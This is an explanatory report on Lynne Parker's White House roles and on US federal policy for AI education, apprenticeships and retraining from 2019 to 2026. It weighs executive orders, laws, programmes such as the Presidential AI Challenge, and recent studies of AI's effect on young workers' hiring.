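# Lynne Parker on AI education, worker retraining and federal AI talent

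## Who is Lynne Parker, and what could her offices do about AI skills?

Lynne Parker is a roboticist from the University of Tennessee, Knoxville, who worked on artificial intelligence policy in the White House from 2018 to 2022 and again from January to August 2025. Both times she worked in the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the President on science and coordinates the work of federal agencies. During her first period there, the government issued its first national AI strategy, and Congress then wrote much of it into law. The strategy and the law both dealt with AI skills: what students should learn, how workers should prepare for changed jobs, and where the country and its government would find AI experts.

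Parker spoke often and in some detail about AI education, worker retraining and federal AI talent, but her power to act on them was more limited. States and school districts run American schools, the Labor Department oversees federal retraining programmes, and each agency hires its own staff under rules from the Office of Personnel Management. OSTP can draft orders for the President to sign, bring agencies together and ask them for plans.

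### From robot teams to the White House

Parker earned her doctorate in computer science at MIT and worked at Oak Ridge National Laboratory before she moved to the university. In *A look inside the White House AI Initiative*, she told Michela Taufer in April 2019 that her research concerned "distributed teams of intelligent robots that can work together" and, later, teams of robots and people. In 2015 and 2016 she directed the National Science Foundation (NSF) division for information and intelligent systems. According to a 2019 biography published by the supercomputing conference SC19, she also co-chaired the task force behind the government's 2016 plan for AI research.

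She joined OSTP in August 2018 as assistant director for AI. She was on loan from her professorship, as the OECD's profile page *Lynne Parker* records. By February 2020 she was deputy US chief technology officer, and in January 2021 she became founding director of the National AI Initiative Office (NAIIO), a new body within OSTP. The Trump White House opened the office in its last days with Parker already in charge, as FedScoop reported at the time, and Biden's team kept her on. *White House A.I. director says U.S. should model Europe's approach to regulation* (Reilly, 2021) incorrectly dates her promotion to the Biden administration.

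She stepped down in August 2022 to return to academia, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, and testified to the Senate in 2023. Trump brought her back at the start of his second term. TechTarget reported that she was appointed counselor to OSTP's director, Michael Kratsios, and executive director of the President's council of science advisers. She served as OSTP's principal deputy director until August 2025.

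### What the 2019 order asked for

On February 11, 2019, six months after Parker arrived, Trump signed the order that launched the American AI Initiative, the national AI strategy. Her SC19 biography says she "helped lead the development" of the initiative. The order, the White House's *Executive Order 13859* (2019), has six objectives, most of them about research, data, standards and security.

Under objective 2(e), which covers skills, agencies were to train "the next generation of American AI researchers and users" through apprenticeships, skills programmes and education in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, with an emphasis on computer science, so that American workers, "including Federal workers", could take full advantage of AI. The Initiative's term for this was an "AI-ready workforce", which includes everyone from a clerk who uses an AI tool to a researcher who invents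 a new method.

The co-chairs of the Select Committee on AI decided which "implementing agencies" were responsible for carrying this out. The White House had set up this committee of senior officials in May 2018 to coordinate federal AI work. OSTP's director co-chairs it with an official from the Commerce Department, the Energy Department or NSF, a position that rotates each year.

Section 7 turns the skills objective into duties. Clause (a) required the heads of implementing agencies that give educational grants to "consider AI as a priority area within existing Federal fellowship and service programs". Since the clause covered only existing programs, no agency had to start a new one. An agency also had only to "consider" AI, so it could decide against making AI a priority and still meet the letter of the order.

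The eligible programmes fell into five groups:

- fellowships, alternative education and training programmes, with fellowships running from high school to graduate school
- awards and funding for early-career university faculty who do AI research
- scholarship for service, in which the government pays for a degree and the student then works for the government for a set period
- direct commissioning, by which the armed forces take in specialists as officers
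- programmes that develop teaching materials and curricula

The curriculum item covers courses that use AI to give each student "personalized and adaptive learning", not lessons about how AI works. Agencies had to give preference to American citizens across all five groups, as far as the law allowed. Each year they had to send the Select Committee's co-chairs their plans for giving AI this priority.

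Clause (b) gave the Select Committee 90 days, until May 12, 2019, to send recommendations on AI education and the workforce to the government's committee on science education. These recommendations were also to focus on American citizens. Clause (c) had the Select Committee provide technical expertise to the National Council for the American Worker, which Trump had created to work on job training. OSTP has since told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of Congress, that this council no longer exists. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that the duty to advise it still applies because the order remains in force. The duties in clause (a) were also still current in July 2025.

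Objective 2(e) mentions apprenticeships and federal workers, but section 7 oddly leaves out apprenticeships and has no clause that provides training for people already on the federal payroll. Scholarship for service and direct commissioning only bring new people into government.

The order also provided no new money. Section 10 made all of it "subject to the availability of appropriations", which is standard wording. For research, agency heads still had to budget a suitable amount for AI, name the programmes that would get it and estimate the spending on each within 90 days of receiving their appropriations. Section 7, which covers skills, has no such requirement and sets no sum or target for the number of fellows, teachers or apprentices. It also didn't require anyone to publish the yearly plans or report their results, although elsewhere in the order Trump required a public notice on federal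 data and a public draft of the guidance on regulation. An outsider therefore couldn't tell from anything the order made public whether a given fellowship went to an AI student because of the order.

There is some evidence that the process worked badly. FedScoop reported that when GAO examined agencies' duties under a related memorandum, some agencies "stated that they were unaware of their designation" as implementing agencies. GAO recommended that OSTP inform them, and OSTP disagreed. The memorandum was not about education, but the same designation determines which agencies have duties under section 7, so an agency that did not know its status had little reason to draw up a yearly plan. *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates*, from Stanford University's AI institute (HAI), refers to earlier assessments that found "weak and inconsistent implementation"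 of the order and two other federal AI directives. That finding is about all three together, not the skills provisions specifically.

In 2019, with the order signed and a new federal website, AI.gov, in place, Parker told Taufer that her office was "making sure we deliver on all of the actions outlined" in the order.

### What Congress added

Congress passed the National AI Initiative Act of 2020 as part of that year's defence bill, and it became law on January 1, 2021. The Act put the Initiative in statute, so a later president could not revoke it by executive order. The U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* lists four purposes, one of which is to prepare "the present and future United States workforce" for AI. It also requires the President to support school, college, vocational and informal education, so that workers and the general public can "create, use, and interact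 with" AI systems.

The firmer duties went to NSF. Under the full text, which the legal archive AGORA reproduces as AGORA's *National AI Initiative Act* (2021), NSF "shall award grants" for AI education from kindergarten to postdoctoral work. That is a stronger verb than "consider". The law covers curricula about AI and its ethics, and access to AI lessons for pupils in different regions and from groups that the field has historically left out. The citizenship preference from Trump's order does not appear in these grants. Congress also told NSF to:

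- help certain universities recruit AI faculty, with up to three years of salary for each new hire
- pay for fellowships in technology ethics
- add AI to an existing scholarship programme for teachers
- set up centres for technical education in AI, which could work on certificates for two-year colleges and on career retraining

For retraining more broadly, the law mostly provided for advice. It required NSF to commission a National Academies study, due within two years, on how AI was affecting jobs and what workers would need. A new outside body, the National AI Advisory Committee, would advise the President and NAIIO on worker displacement and training, among a dozen other subjects.

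Congress authorised about $4.8 billion for NSF's AI research and education over fiscal years 2021 to 2025, with the annual amount rising from $868 million to $1.055 billion. An authorisation is only a ceiling on what Congress may later provide. The sum covered research and education together, with no share set aside for education. The other sums in the law went to the Energy Department and two agencies of the Commerce Department. The law authorised nothing for the Departments of Labor and Education, whose programmes reach most of the workers and pupils in question.

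Reporting improved somewhat. The Select Committee took on the role of an interagency committee that had to write a strategic plan with goals and "metrics", including for how agencies would support and coordinate AI education and training. It also had to send Congress an annual report. That report had to summarize spending and describe federally funded AI research institutes, but it didn't have to count the people taught, retrained or hired.

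### What NAIIO could do, and whether it still exists

When the White House announced NAIIO in January 2021, it gave the office the task of "overseeing and implementing the United States national AI strategy". Under the U.S. Code, the director's four duties are more modest: to give technical and administrative support to the coordinating and advisory committees, to act as the contact point on federal AI activities, to conduct public outreach, and to promote government-wide use of what the Initiative produces.

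None of those duties comes with the power to make grants, set a curriculum, approve an apprenticeship or hire a data scientist for another agency. NAIIO did not control its own staffing either, since the law expected part of its staff to come on loan from other agencies. The President could formally act through the office to support AI education, but NSF and other agencies held the money for it. As director, Parker could persuade and convene. Reilly reported that when she described the Initiative's goals at a conference in November 2021, the third was "to make sure that we're educating people" for AI jobs. Her office had no classrooms or training budget of its own to do that.

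A staff list from OSTP (2023) names Wade Shen as director in October 2023, after Parker had left. The Biden White House later named Deirdre Mulligan director. She had also succeeded Parker as deputy chief technology officer.

It is less clear whether NAIIO still operates in 2026. The law requiring it is still in force, and the Initiative as a whole does not expire until January 2031. In September 2025, GAO listed NAIIO as an office within OSTP with a director and borrowed staff. But GAO relied on laws, charters, websites and written comments because OSTP officials declined to meet its auditors, so the listing is weak evidence that anyone was working there.

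Later documents suggest otherwise. The yearly report to Congress on AI spending still had NAIIO in its title in November 2024, when the National Science and Technology Council published the *NITRD and NAIIO Supplement to the President's FY2025 Budget* (2024). The council's next edition, the *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), is still the annual report the law requires, but NAIIO no longer appears in the title or the list of abbreviations. A hearing paper from January 2026, the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), describes coordination of the Initiative as OSTP's task. In late 2026, GovCIO Media's *Who's in Charge of AI and SI at Top Federal Agencies* named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as the White House's lead on AI and head of a new "Super Intelligence Force".

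None of this amounts to closing NAIIO, and no president alone could abolish the legal requirement. NAIIO most likely still exists in law, while OSTP does any coordination that continues. Congress may change this arrangement. In June 2026 the House science committee advanced a bill to amend the 2020 Act and create a new centre on AI, according to the American Institute of Physics' bill tracker, *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026).

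### Which ideas were Parker's own

Parker worked mostly through other people's institutions, so her own proposals can be hard to identify. The best evidence of her views is her speeches, interviews and testimony. Their dates matter, because she spoke as an official with a policy to defend in 2018–2022 and in 2025, but not in between.

Reports that Parker co-signed are less direct evidence of her own views. MeriTalk reported in February 2020 that she and Kratsios, then the US chief technology officer, signed the letter that opens the Year One report on the American AI Initiative. Her signature makes it fair to say that she endorsed the report, but not that each programme in it was her idea.

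Policies made while Parker served in an administration are the administration's, unless something ties her to them in particular. For example, she was principal deputy director of OSTP when it led the drafting of Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025, but her title alone does not make her the author of the plan's proposals on skills. Her official biography ties her directly to Executive Order 13859 as a whole, but does not identify who wrote section 7.

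## What did Parker propose for AI education from school to graduate study, and what was carried out?

On March 27, 2019, six weeks after Trump launched the American AI Initiative, Parker presented the administration's AI policy in a slide deck, *Overview of Administration Activities in Artificial Intelligence* (2019). She called for "AI-ready education at all levels", covering kindergarten through college, retraining and the research workforce. The country "urgently needs workers who are skilled in STEM" (science, technology, engineering and mathematics), she wrote. She did not specify what students at each level should learn about AI, how many the government should reach or what it would cost.

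White House OSTP's *American Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2020) is the fullest official account of the initiative's first year. Parker and Kratsios signed its opening letter, which lists achievements in research funding, international principles, technical standards and regulation, but none in education. A later three-page chapter covers education and training.

### Schools

For schools, Parker's slides and the Year One report relied on the same two sums. In September 2017, Trump signed a memorandum directing the Education Department to put $200 million in grants into STEM education, particularly computer science. Companies committed another $300 million.

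This money was for science and computing in general. As White House OSTP described the grants, a project without AI could qualify. The memorandum came 17 months before the Initiative and almost a year before Parker joined OSTP, so it cannot be credited to either.

The chapter's other school items were similar. One, a five-year federal plan for STEM education from December 2018, aimed to give more pupils access to computer science and "computational thinking", roughly the skill of breaking a problem into steps a computer can carry out. Another, the NSF programme CSforAll, supports computer science from preschool to the end of high school. OSTP acknowledged that other federal efforts were handling general STEM education relevant to AI. It named no new school programme on AI itself.

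OSTP also saw AI as a teaching tool. It suggested that virtual tutors could adapt lessons to each pupil and complement human teachers, though some of these tools were still in development.

### Undergraduates and graduate students

For older students, the government's method was to open existing fellowships and grants to AI, as section 7 of the 2019 order asked.

In the Year One report, OSTP listed dozens of programmes at eight agencies that were supporting students and early-career researchers in AI. Among them were:

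- the Energy Department's Computational Science Graduate Fellowship, for doctoral students in fields that use high-performance computing
- the Defense Department's National Defense Science and Engineering Graduate Fellowship, which pays for three years of graduate study
- NSF's Research Experiences for Undergraduates, which places undergraduates in research projects

*Research and Teach AI*, a Biden-era page on the government's AI.gov website, lists AI as one of 19 disciplines in which a student could hold the defence fellowship. It describes the Energy Department's fellowship as covering AI as one of many uses of powerful computers.

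OSTP's list is weak evidence that the order changed anything. It has no figures for AI students or spending, and no comparison with the years before 2019. It includes a marine policy fellowship, so a programme may have needed only a few fellows with AI projects to be listed. The order came with no new money, so unless Congress enlarged a programme, an extra place for an AI student probably meant one fewer for someone in another field.

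### Researchers

The government did more for researchers. NSF set up the National AI Research Institutes, university-based centres that each bring several institutions together around a research theme. OSTP expected them to help train the workforce, "particularly of AI researchers". Federal News Network's interview with Parker reported that by the time she left in August 2022, the institutes accounted for $360 million in investment and covered 40 states and the District of Columbia. The Agriculture and Homeland Security departments were partners, along with Google, Amazon, Intel and Accenture.

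Parker told the outlet that the institutes were good for competitiveness because they "bring together experts and students across many different disciplines". The $360 million paid for research as well as training, so not all of it was spending on education.

In the same interview she argued for the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a proposed national pool of computing power, data and tools. She said that serious AI research needs large computers and large datasets, and that mostly big technology companies, wealthy universities and national laboratories have them, so talented people elsewhere struggle to enter the field. She argued that the United States would have to let "the full and diverse talent of the nation" contribute to keep its lead, and she saw the value of the NAIRR in "democratizing access to these resources".

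Parker and NSF led the task force that designed the resource. The task force issued an interim report in May 2022 and expected to finish that November, three months after she left.

NSF launched a pilot of the NAIRR in January 2024. It connects researchers and students to computing, data, software, AI models and training materials, and NSF also surveyed educators on how they would use it. The NAIRR was still a pilot in July 2025, when NSF's acting director, Brian Stone, announced that the agency would soon unveil the next phase, according to AIP. Of Parker's education proposals, this one shows the clearest connection between her argument and something students can use, although NSF built it after she had left.

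### AI.gov and the missing plans

In her 2019 slides, Parker presented AI.gov as an "all of government" portal for federal AI activities. For most of her tenure, the site was mainly a collection of documents. In August 2022 it listed more than 20 agency strategies and related documents, and policy papers on subjects such as the STEM workforce. These would have been more useful to officials than to teachers planning lessons.

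The later Biden-era page was more practical. It directed graduate students to fellowships and teachers to an Education Department report on AI in the classroom. It also advertised EducateAI, through which NSF invited schools and colleges to seek funding for AI curricula in high school and undergraduate classes. AI.gov still only referred people to programmes that the agencies ran and funded.

The 2019 order, *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2019), did not require the government to publish the Select Committee's 90-day recommendations on education or the agencies' yearly plans for fellowships. These documents would show how the government carried out the order, but it is unclear whether it ever published them.

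The Year One report came out nine months after the 90-day deadline, but its education chapter does not mention the recommendations. OSTP wrote only that the Select Committee "is providing expertise" to the National Council for the American Worker for a future workforce strategy. The list of fellowships is the closest thing in the report to the yearly plans.

Outside researchers had similar trouble finding out how the order as a whole was being carried out. Stanford HAI's *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy* (2022) called for better reporting and tracking of what the order and two related measures required. When Biden's White House later published its progress on a new AI order, Stanford HAI welcomed the change from "prior opacity on implementation".

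### The Georgetown criticism

In October 2021, while Parker was running NAIIO, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) argued that the country had no dedicated policy on AI education and the AI workforce. Gehlhaus, Koslosky and colleagues (2021) wrote in *U.S. AI Workforce* that it instead had "a piecemeal approach based on inconsistent definitions of the AI workforce". Some policymakers thought mainly of top PhDs and immigration, while others quickly defaulted to STEM. The researchers also criticized Parker's office, writing that its education and training arm was supposed to focus on AI but "in practice, emphasizes STEM".

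They gave several reasons why STEM policy was not enough. AI education also covers bias, governance and ethics. Many people who work on AI products have nontechnical jobs, and by the authors' broad definition the AI workforce already included 14 million people in 2019, or 9 percent of US employment. Schools also had no agreed definition of AI education to follow.

They also feared that AI education would go the way of STEM education, which many agencies had funded with little coordination. They counted 16 agencies with STEM education programmes. An earlier study for Congress had found between 105 and 254 such programmes, depending on what it counted.

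Gehlhaus and colleagues proposed that NAIIO's education arm ask Congress for five years of funding. It would oversee all federal money for AI education and report on it each year. It would also compile a public dashboard where families and teachers could search by state for courses, contests, clubs and scholarships, and hold workshops where states and schools could share what worked.

The criticism fits Parker's 2019 slides well, since her evidence on schools was entirely about STEM and computing. That emphasis can reasonably be defended, because only about half of American high schools offered computer science in 2021, and it is hard to teach how a machine-learning system works in a school that teaches no programming. Gehlhaus and colleagues themselves treated STEM as a core part of AI education. But this defence doesn't cover ethics, or the literacy a pupil needs to judge a chatbot's answer.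 The charge of inconsistent definitions is weaker against OSTP, whose Year One report used a single broad definition covering both novices and experts.

Their coordination plan also had a legal problem, because NAIIO could not have overseen other agencies' education budgets without authority from Congress. A dashboard and workshops were more realistic, and the later AI.gov page did a small part of this by collecting some programmes in one place.

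The Trump administration gave the job of coordination to a new body in 2025, when Parker was back at OSTP.

### The 2025 order on AI education

On April 23, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14277, *Advancing Artificial Intelligence Education for American Youth* (Federal Register, 2025). Unlike the 2019 order, it is entirely about education and training, and most of it concerns schools. It made "AI literacy and proficiency" national policy and created the White House Task Force on AI Education to carry out that policy. OSTP's director chairs the Task Force, whose members include the secretaries of education, labor, energy and agriculture and the director of NSF.

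The order assigned work on schools to several of them:

- The Task Force's agencies were to seek partnerships with AI companies, universities and nonprofits to produce online lessons in AI literacy and critical thinking.
- The Education Secretary had 90 days to issue guidance on how schools and states could use federal grants for AI-based teaching materials, tutoring and career advice.
- The Task Force had 90 days to identify federal resources, such as the AI Research Institutes, that could support partnerships with states and school districts.

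The Education Secretary had 120 days to start giving AI priority in existing teacher-training grants. The priority covered cutting paperwork, improving how schools train and evaluate teachers, helping teachers of every subject include the basics of AI in their lessons, and preparing specialists to teach computer science and AI. NSF was to give priority to research on AI in education and create training for teachers within its existing programmes. The Agriculture Department was to do similar work through 4-H, its youth programme, and its network of local educators.

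The order requires teaching about AI, which the school programmes of 2019 and 2020 had not clearly done. But it also promotes using AI to teach other subjects, and a department could satisfy much of the order by paying for AI tutoring software. Like its predecessor, the order relies on existing funds.

The clause on fellowships closely follows the one from 2019. Both orders tell agencies to "consider AI as a priority area within existing Federal fellowship" programmes, with these differences:

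| | 2019 order, section 7(a) | 2025 order, section 8(e) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Agencies that give educational grants, if the Select Committee's co-chairs have designated them | All agencies that give educational grants |
| Deadline | None | August 21, 2025 |
| Programmes | Fellowships, awards for early-career faculty, scholarship for service, military direct commissioning, curriculum programmes | Fellowships and scholarship for service |
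| Preference for US citizens | Yes, where the law allows | No |
| Reporting | Yearly plans to the co-chairs | None |

The newer clause fixes one fault, since the duty now applies to an agency whether or not anyone has designated it. But it drops the yearly plans, which makes the result even harder to check. The 2019 duties remained in force, so an agency that gives fellowships may now come under both clauses.

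No public record shows who drafted the wording that the second order repeats from the first. Parker may have had a hand in it, since she helped lead the development of the first order and was second in command at OSTP when Trump signed the second, but any OSTP lawyer could have copied the old text. The best evidence of her involvement is the farewell message she posted on LinkedIn in August 2025. According to MeriTalk, she listed the launch of national initiatives in AI innovation and education among the achievements of her time at OSTP, and credited her colleagues' teamwork for every achievement. That most likely refers to Order 14277, but it does not show which parts she worked on.

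### The Task Force and the Presidential AI Challenge

The administration began by seeking support from companies. In June 2025, the White House (2025) announced that more than 60 organizations had pledged funding, teaching materials, technology or training for pupils and teachers over four years.

The online lessons came more slowly. The order called for them to be ready for classrooms within 180 days after the Task Force formally announced its first partnerships. If the June pledge counts as that announcement, the deadline passed by the end of 2025. In January 2026, AI.gov's *AI education* page still listed more information about the resources as "coming soon".

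Kratsios chaired the Task Force's third meeting on December 11, 2025. The White House (2025) reported that members heard from an official of Ohio's education department, the founder of an AI company that serves schools and a co-founder of the parents' group Moms for Liberty. A task force of this rank partly addresses the Georgetown complaint by bringing the main agencies together under one chair. But when CSET reviewed progress in late 2025, it still described the country's workforce training as "a patchwork instead of a cohesive infrastructure".

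The Task Force's most visible product is the Presidential AI Challenge, a national contest for pupils and teachers. The order required a plan within 90 days, by July 22, 2025, and the White House published the guidebook in August. Melania Trump opened the contest on August 26, according to the White House's *First Lady Melania Trump Launches Nationwide Presidential AI Challenge* (2025). Parker had announced her departure about two weeks earlier, so others ran the contest from its first day.

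Student teams could write a proposal for using AI on a problem in their community or build a working tool. Teachers could devise a new way to teach an AI concept or make an AI tool for managing their classroom. Teams submitted their work by January 2026 and competed at state, regional and national levels. National champions in the middle school, high school and teachers' categories won $10,000 each. For elementary pupils, the $10,000 went to the school or community group.

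By December more than 5,000 students and 1,000 educators had registered. At the awards ceremony on June 9, 2026, the first lady said more than 20,000 students had taken part, from all 50 states, the District of Columbia, Puerto Rico and Defense Department schools in ten countries, according to the White House's *First Lady Melania Trump Honors America's Next Generation of Top AI Talent* (2026). Kratsios said that students had produced more than 2,500 projects, UPI reported. That would be up to eight students per project, but the six winning student teams had between one and five members, so some of the 20,000 may have signed up without submitting anything.

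The winners included four pupils from Alcoa, Tennessee, who made a homework helper, and a Pennsylvania student whose tool helps investigators identify hotel rooms in evidence photographs. Two champion entries came from teachers. Carrie Robledo of Star, North Carolina, had her second-graders train an image classifier to recognize insects, using local examples to teach them how machine learning works. NSF had helped fund her team, which is one documented case of the agency supporting AI teaching in an elementary classroom. This was much closer to Parker's proposal for AI education at "all levels" than the computing grants of 2017 were.

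It is harder to tell whether the contest taught most entrants much about AI. Langreo and Prothero (2026), in *White House Honors AI Challenge Winners as Tech Backlash Grows*, interviewed two education executives who liked its hands-on approach but doubted its depth. Karim Meghji, who heads the computer science nonprofit CodeAI, compared it to learning physics by throwing rocks in the air, and asked whether anyone had connected the throwing to "foundational learning". Lisa O'Masta of Learning.com pointed out that many projects dealt with sensitive subjects, which require students to understand privacy, bias and human oversight. The guidebook did include questions about responsible use. The administration has not published any measure of what the entrants learned, and the number of participants does not show this.

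Many schools were already teaching students about AI. In December 2025 and January 2026, the EdWeek Research Center surveyed a nationally representative sample of 499 teachers, principals and district leaders. Nearly eight in ten said high school students in their district were learning what AI is and how to use it responsibly, and 73 percent said the same of students in grades six to eight. The Center did not test whether federal policy contributed to this, and districts may well have acted on their own after chatbots reached their classrooms.

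Some politicians in both parties have since become more wary. Utah banned the use of AI for grading and for essential decisions about students. By June 2026 Senators Tommy Tuberville, a Republican, and Lisa Blunt Rochester, a Democrat, had asked GAO to investigate how AI in schools affects student achievement, teacher training and special education.

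## How did Parker expect AI to change jobs, and what retraining followed?

Parker expected AI to change most jobs but eliminate few. At a National Academy of Public Administration event on April 18, 2019, she said it was likely that "most of us will have some tasks or parts of our jobs" affected by AI and automation, but that most people need not fear losing their jobs completely, according to Federal Times. She said some jobs might go away where AI was particularly well suited to the work, but "most studies say that is a small percentage."

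In the remarks that Federal Times quoted, Parker named no study and gave no figure or date, so her forecast is hard to prove wrong. The article also mentioned a 2018 World Economic Forum prediction that automation would displace 75 million jobs worldwide by 2022 while 133 million new ones appeared. Even if that had come true, many people would have needed retraining, because displaced workers are not automatically qualified for new jobs. In her slides the month before, Parker had listed both "lost jobs" and a mismatch between the available occupations and workers' skills as problems. The 2019 order dealt with skills but, as MeriTalk pointed out that October, did not address jobs that automation could make obsolete.

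By February 2024 Parker was back at the University of Tennessee, running its AI initiative. When people asked whether AI would replace them, she said no, "but someone who knows how to leverage AI tools in the workforce will" (Biefeldt, 2024, *Lynne Parker plans to level up Tennessee's approach to artificial intelligence*). She wanted AI courses in every field of study. The university had started two introductory courses, and she was planning an "Applied AI" degree that students could add to any major.

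### What the 2026 evidence shows

The best evidence against a simple version of her forecast concerns young workers. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP to compare employment across occupations ranked by exposure to AI, roughly how much of the work AI could do or speed up. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11 percent in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew about 10 percent in the rest. Employment in the exposed group was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the other occupations.

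Parker's forecast holds up for most workers in this study. The researchers found no widespread displacement across the economy, and experienced workers had no comparable gap. But she was talking about people losing jobs, and the change came mainly from employers hiring fewer young people. She could be right about people who already have jobs and still miss the group in most difficulty, graduates who can't get a first job.

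It is less clear that AI caused the gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive. The gap remained when they left out technology firms and when they controlled for rising interest rates and remote work. It also appeared mainly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to assist with them. But the gap shrank when they controlled for education, and some of the divergence began before generative AI was in wide use. National surveys also show smaller gaps than the ADP data.

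Iscenko and Millet (2026) argue that the timing is wrong, because job vacancies in the most exposed fifth of occupations peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT was released. They think employment fell later because employers had already stopped replacing people who left. This could well explain how the decline began, but it explains less well why the gap grew from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent in June 2026.

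Remote work is another possible cause. *The Broken Ladder*, by Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler, examined 243 million new-hire records and 407 million job postings from four English-speaking countries between 2017 and 2025. HCAMag's *Is it really AI hollowing out Canadian junior jobs* reports that exposure to AI and exposure to remote work each seemed to predict the fall in early-career hiring, but the AI effect largely disappeared once the researchers separated the two. That conflicts with the Stanford result, although the Stanford team measured people on payrolls rather than new hires. AI can help with many of the jobs that people can do from home, so the answer may depend on how each team scored those jobs.

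French researchers found a similar pattern among young people. In *Generative AI* (Banque de France, October 2026), Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues studied permanent contracts from January 2019 to March 2026. They had a language model rate how well AI could do the tasks in each occupation. Translators, interpreters and journalists were among the most exposed. According to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell 28 percent in the most exposed occupations after November 2022, against 7.5 percent in the least exposed. Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026) reported that the difference narrowed with age.

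But young people were also leaving these jobs less often. Contract endings fell 23 percent in the most exposed occupations and 6 percent in the least exposed. Employers may have hired fewer people because fewer posts opened up, or workers may have stayed because they saw fewer openings elsewhere. The Banque de France found no significant difference in total employment between firms that reported heavy AI use and other firms. The fall in hiring therefore doesn't imply an equal loss of jobs.

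The Canadian evidence is more favourable to Parker. In November 2026, Statistics Canada researchers found little evidence that AI was to blame for a decline in youth hiring (MoneySense, *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*). In an earlier study for the agency, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, Mehdi and Frenette (2026) found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, whether or not an occupation was exposed to AI. They could not separate AI's effects from those of the pandemic's aftermath, rapid population change and trade tensions with the United States.

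However, Bank of Canada researchers found that unemployed Canadians' chances of getting a job had declined in highly exposed occupations relative to less exposed ones, while workers in both groups kept losing or leaving jobs at about the same rate. They traced this decline back to 2019, so generative AI can't be the whole explanation. The OECD's *Young people, labour markets and AI* (2026) also finds that the job market for young people began worsening before ChatGPT, and it finds no evidence so far that AI is responsible.

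None of these studies tests Parker's 2024 answer, because they compare occupations rather than workers in the same occupation who can and can't use AI. But one Stanford finding suggests her answer is incomplete. Employment fell among young workers in occupations that depend on knowledge available in textbooks and written procedures, and rose among experienced workers in occupations that depend on knowledge gained through practice. An AI course teaches only some of what those experienced workers know, and students are more likely to learn the rest in a job or an apprenticeship.

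### The Council, apprenticeships and the Pledge

The retraining measures the White House presented as part of the American AI Initiative were older and broader than the Initiative. Parker's slides named only one of them, the National Council for the American Worker. The Year One report, which she co-signed, added apprenticeships and the Pledge to America's Workers. Trump had started all three before Parker joined OSTP in August 2018.

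Trump created the Council, which no longer exists, in July 2018 to develop a national strategy for training workers. In March 2019, Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross and Ivanka Trump launched an advisory board for it. The Initiative contributed through the Select Committee, which gave the Council technical advice.

The apprenticeship scheme began with an order Trump signed in June 2017. In a registered apprenticeship, the Labor Department or a state approves a programme of paid work and instruction. Trump wanted to add "industry-recognized" apprenticeships, which trade groups, companies and other outside bodies could approve instead. A task force under Labor Secretary Alexander Acosta made 26 recommendations in May 2018, according to an archived White House page.

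Supporters hoped that employers would set up programmes faster with less government paperwork. The risk was weaker protection for apprentices, since the bodies vouching for quality could have close ties to the employers. The Labor Department issued its final rule in March 2020, a month after the Year One report listed the scheme among the government's achievements. President Biden revoked the 2017 order in February 2021, and the department withdrew the rule in September 2022, which left little time to see whether the scheme worked as supporters hoped.

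Under the much larger Pledge, companies and trade groups promised to expand "education, training, and reskilling opportunities", usually over five years. By February 2019, more than 200 companies had promised over 6.5 million opportunities. A year later, the White House OSTP put the total at over 400 companies and more than 14 million opportunities, or about 35,000 per company.

A pledged opportunity was a promised place in education or training. The White House and OSTP accounts do not set a minimum length or require the training to involve AI, so a short course at work could apparently count the same as a long apprenticeship. Neither account reports how many people started or completed training, so the 14 million pledged opportunities do not show how many workers gained a skill. The accounts also do not report how many of these places companies would have offered anyway.

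The government also paid for research and technical training through NSF. NSF's programme The Future of Work at the Human-Technology Frontier, which Parker included in her slides, supported both studies of how people work with machines and new technologies to help them do so. NSF also offered $66 million in the 2019 fiscal year for Advanced Technological Education, which improves the training of technicians. That programme covers many technologies, so only part of the money could have gone to AI.

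### Retraining since 2025

Trump's second administration again promoted apprenticeships, this time registered ones. Executive Order 14277, issued in April 2025 on AI education, directed the Labor Secretary to set goals for registered apprenticeships in AI-related occupations. It also gave the Secretary 120 days to encourage states to spend existing federal workforce grants on AI skills.

Executive Order 14278, signed the same month, covered skilled trades and had a much bigger target. It gave the Labor, Commerce and Education departments 120 days to produce a plan to exceed one million new active apprentices. They appear to have missed the late-August deadline, and CSET could still find no public plan in late 2025.

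In June 2025 the Labor Department awarded nearly $84 million to states and territories to expand registered apprenticeships. Alabama and Colorado received $12.5 million that September for work including an online apprenticeship catalogue in Alabama and better routes from school into apprenticeships in Colorado. These grants were for apprenticeships in general, and the awards alone do not show how many new apprentices they produced or how many of those worked with AI.

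The administration also asked Congress to merge 11 workforce programmes into a single $2.9 billion grant, with at least 10 percent for apprenticeships. That would be $290 million, although CSET gives the apprenticeship share as about $88.9 million. A single grant could spare states from managing many separate ones, and GAO had been warning about overlapping programmes since 2000. But an earlier Trump plan to merge Education and Labor Department work had stalled because it needed approval from Congress. CSET doubted the new plan would reduce bureaucracy. In earlier research on cybersecurity jobs, it had cited employers' lack of interest as one barrier to apprenticeships.

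Order 14278 also led to *America's Talent Strategy*, which the three departments published in August 2025. It proposes giving employers more influence over training and states more freedom to run it. States that apply for funds will have to set targets for placing people in apprenticeships, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *New Talent Strategy Targets Industry Role in Federal AI Workforce*. That would be an improvement on the Pledge, because states can count placements.

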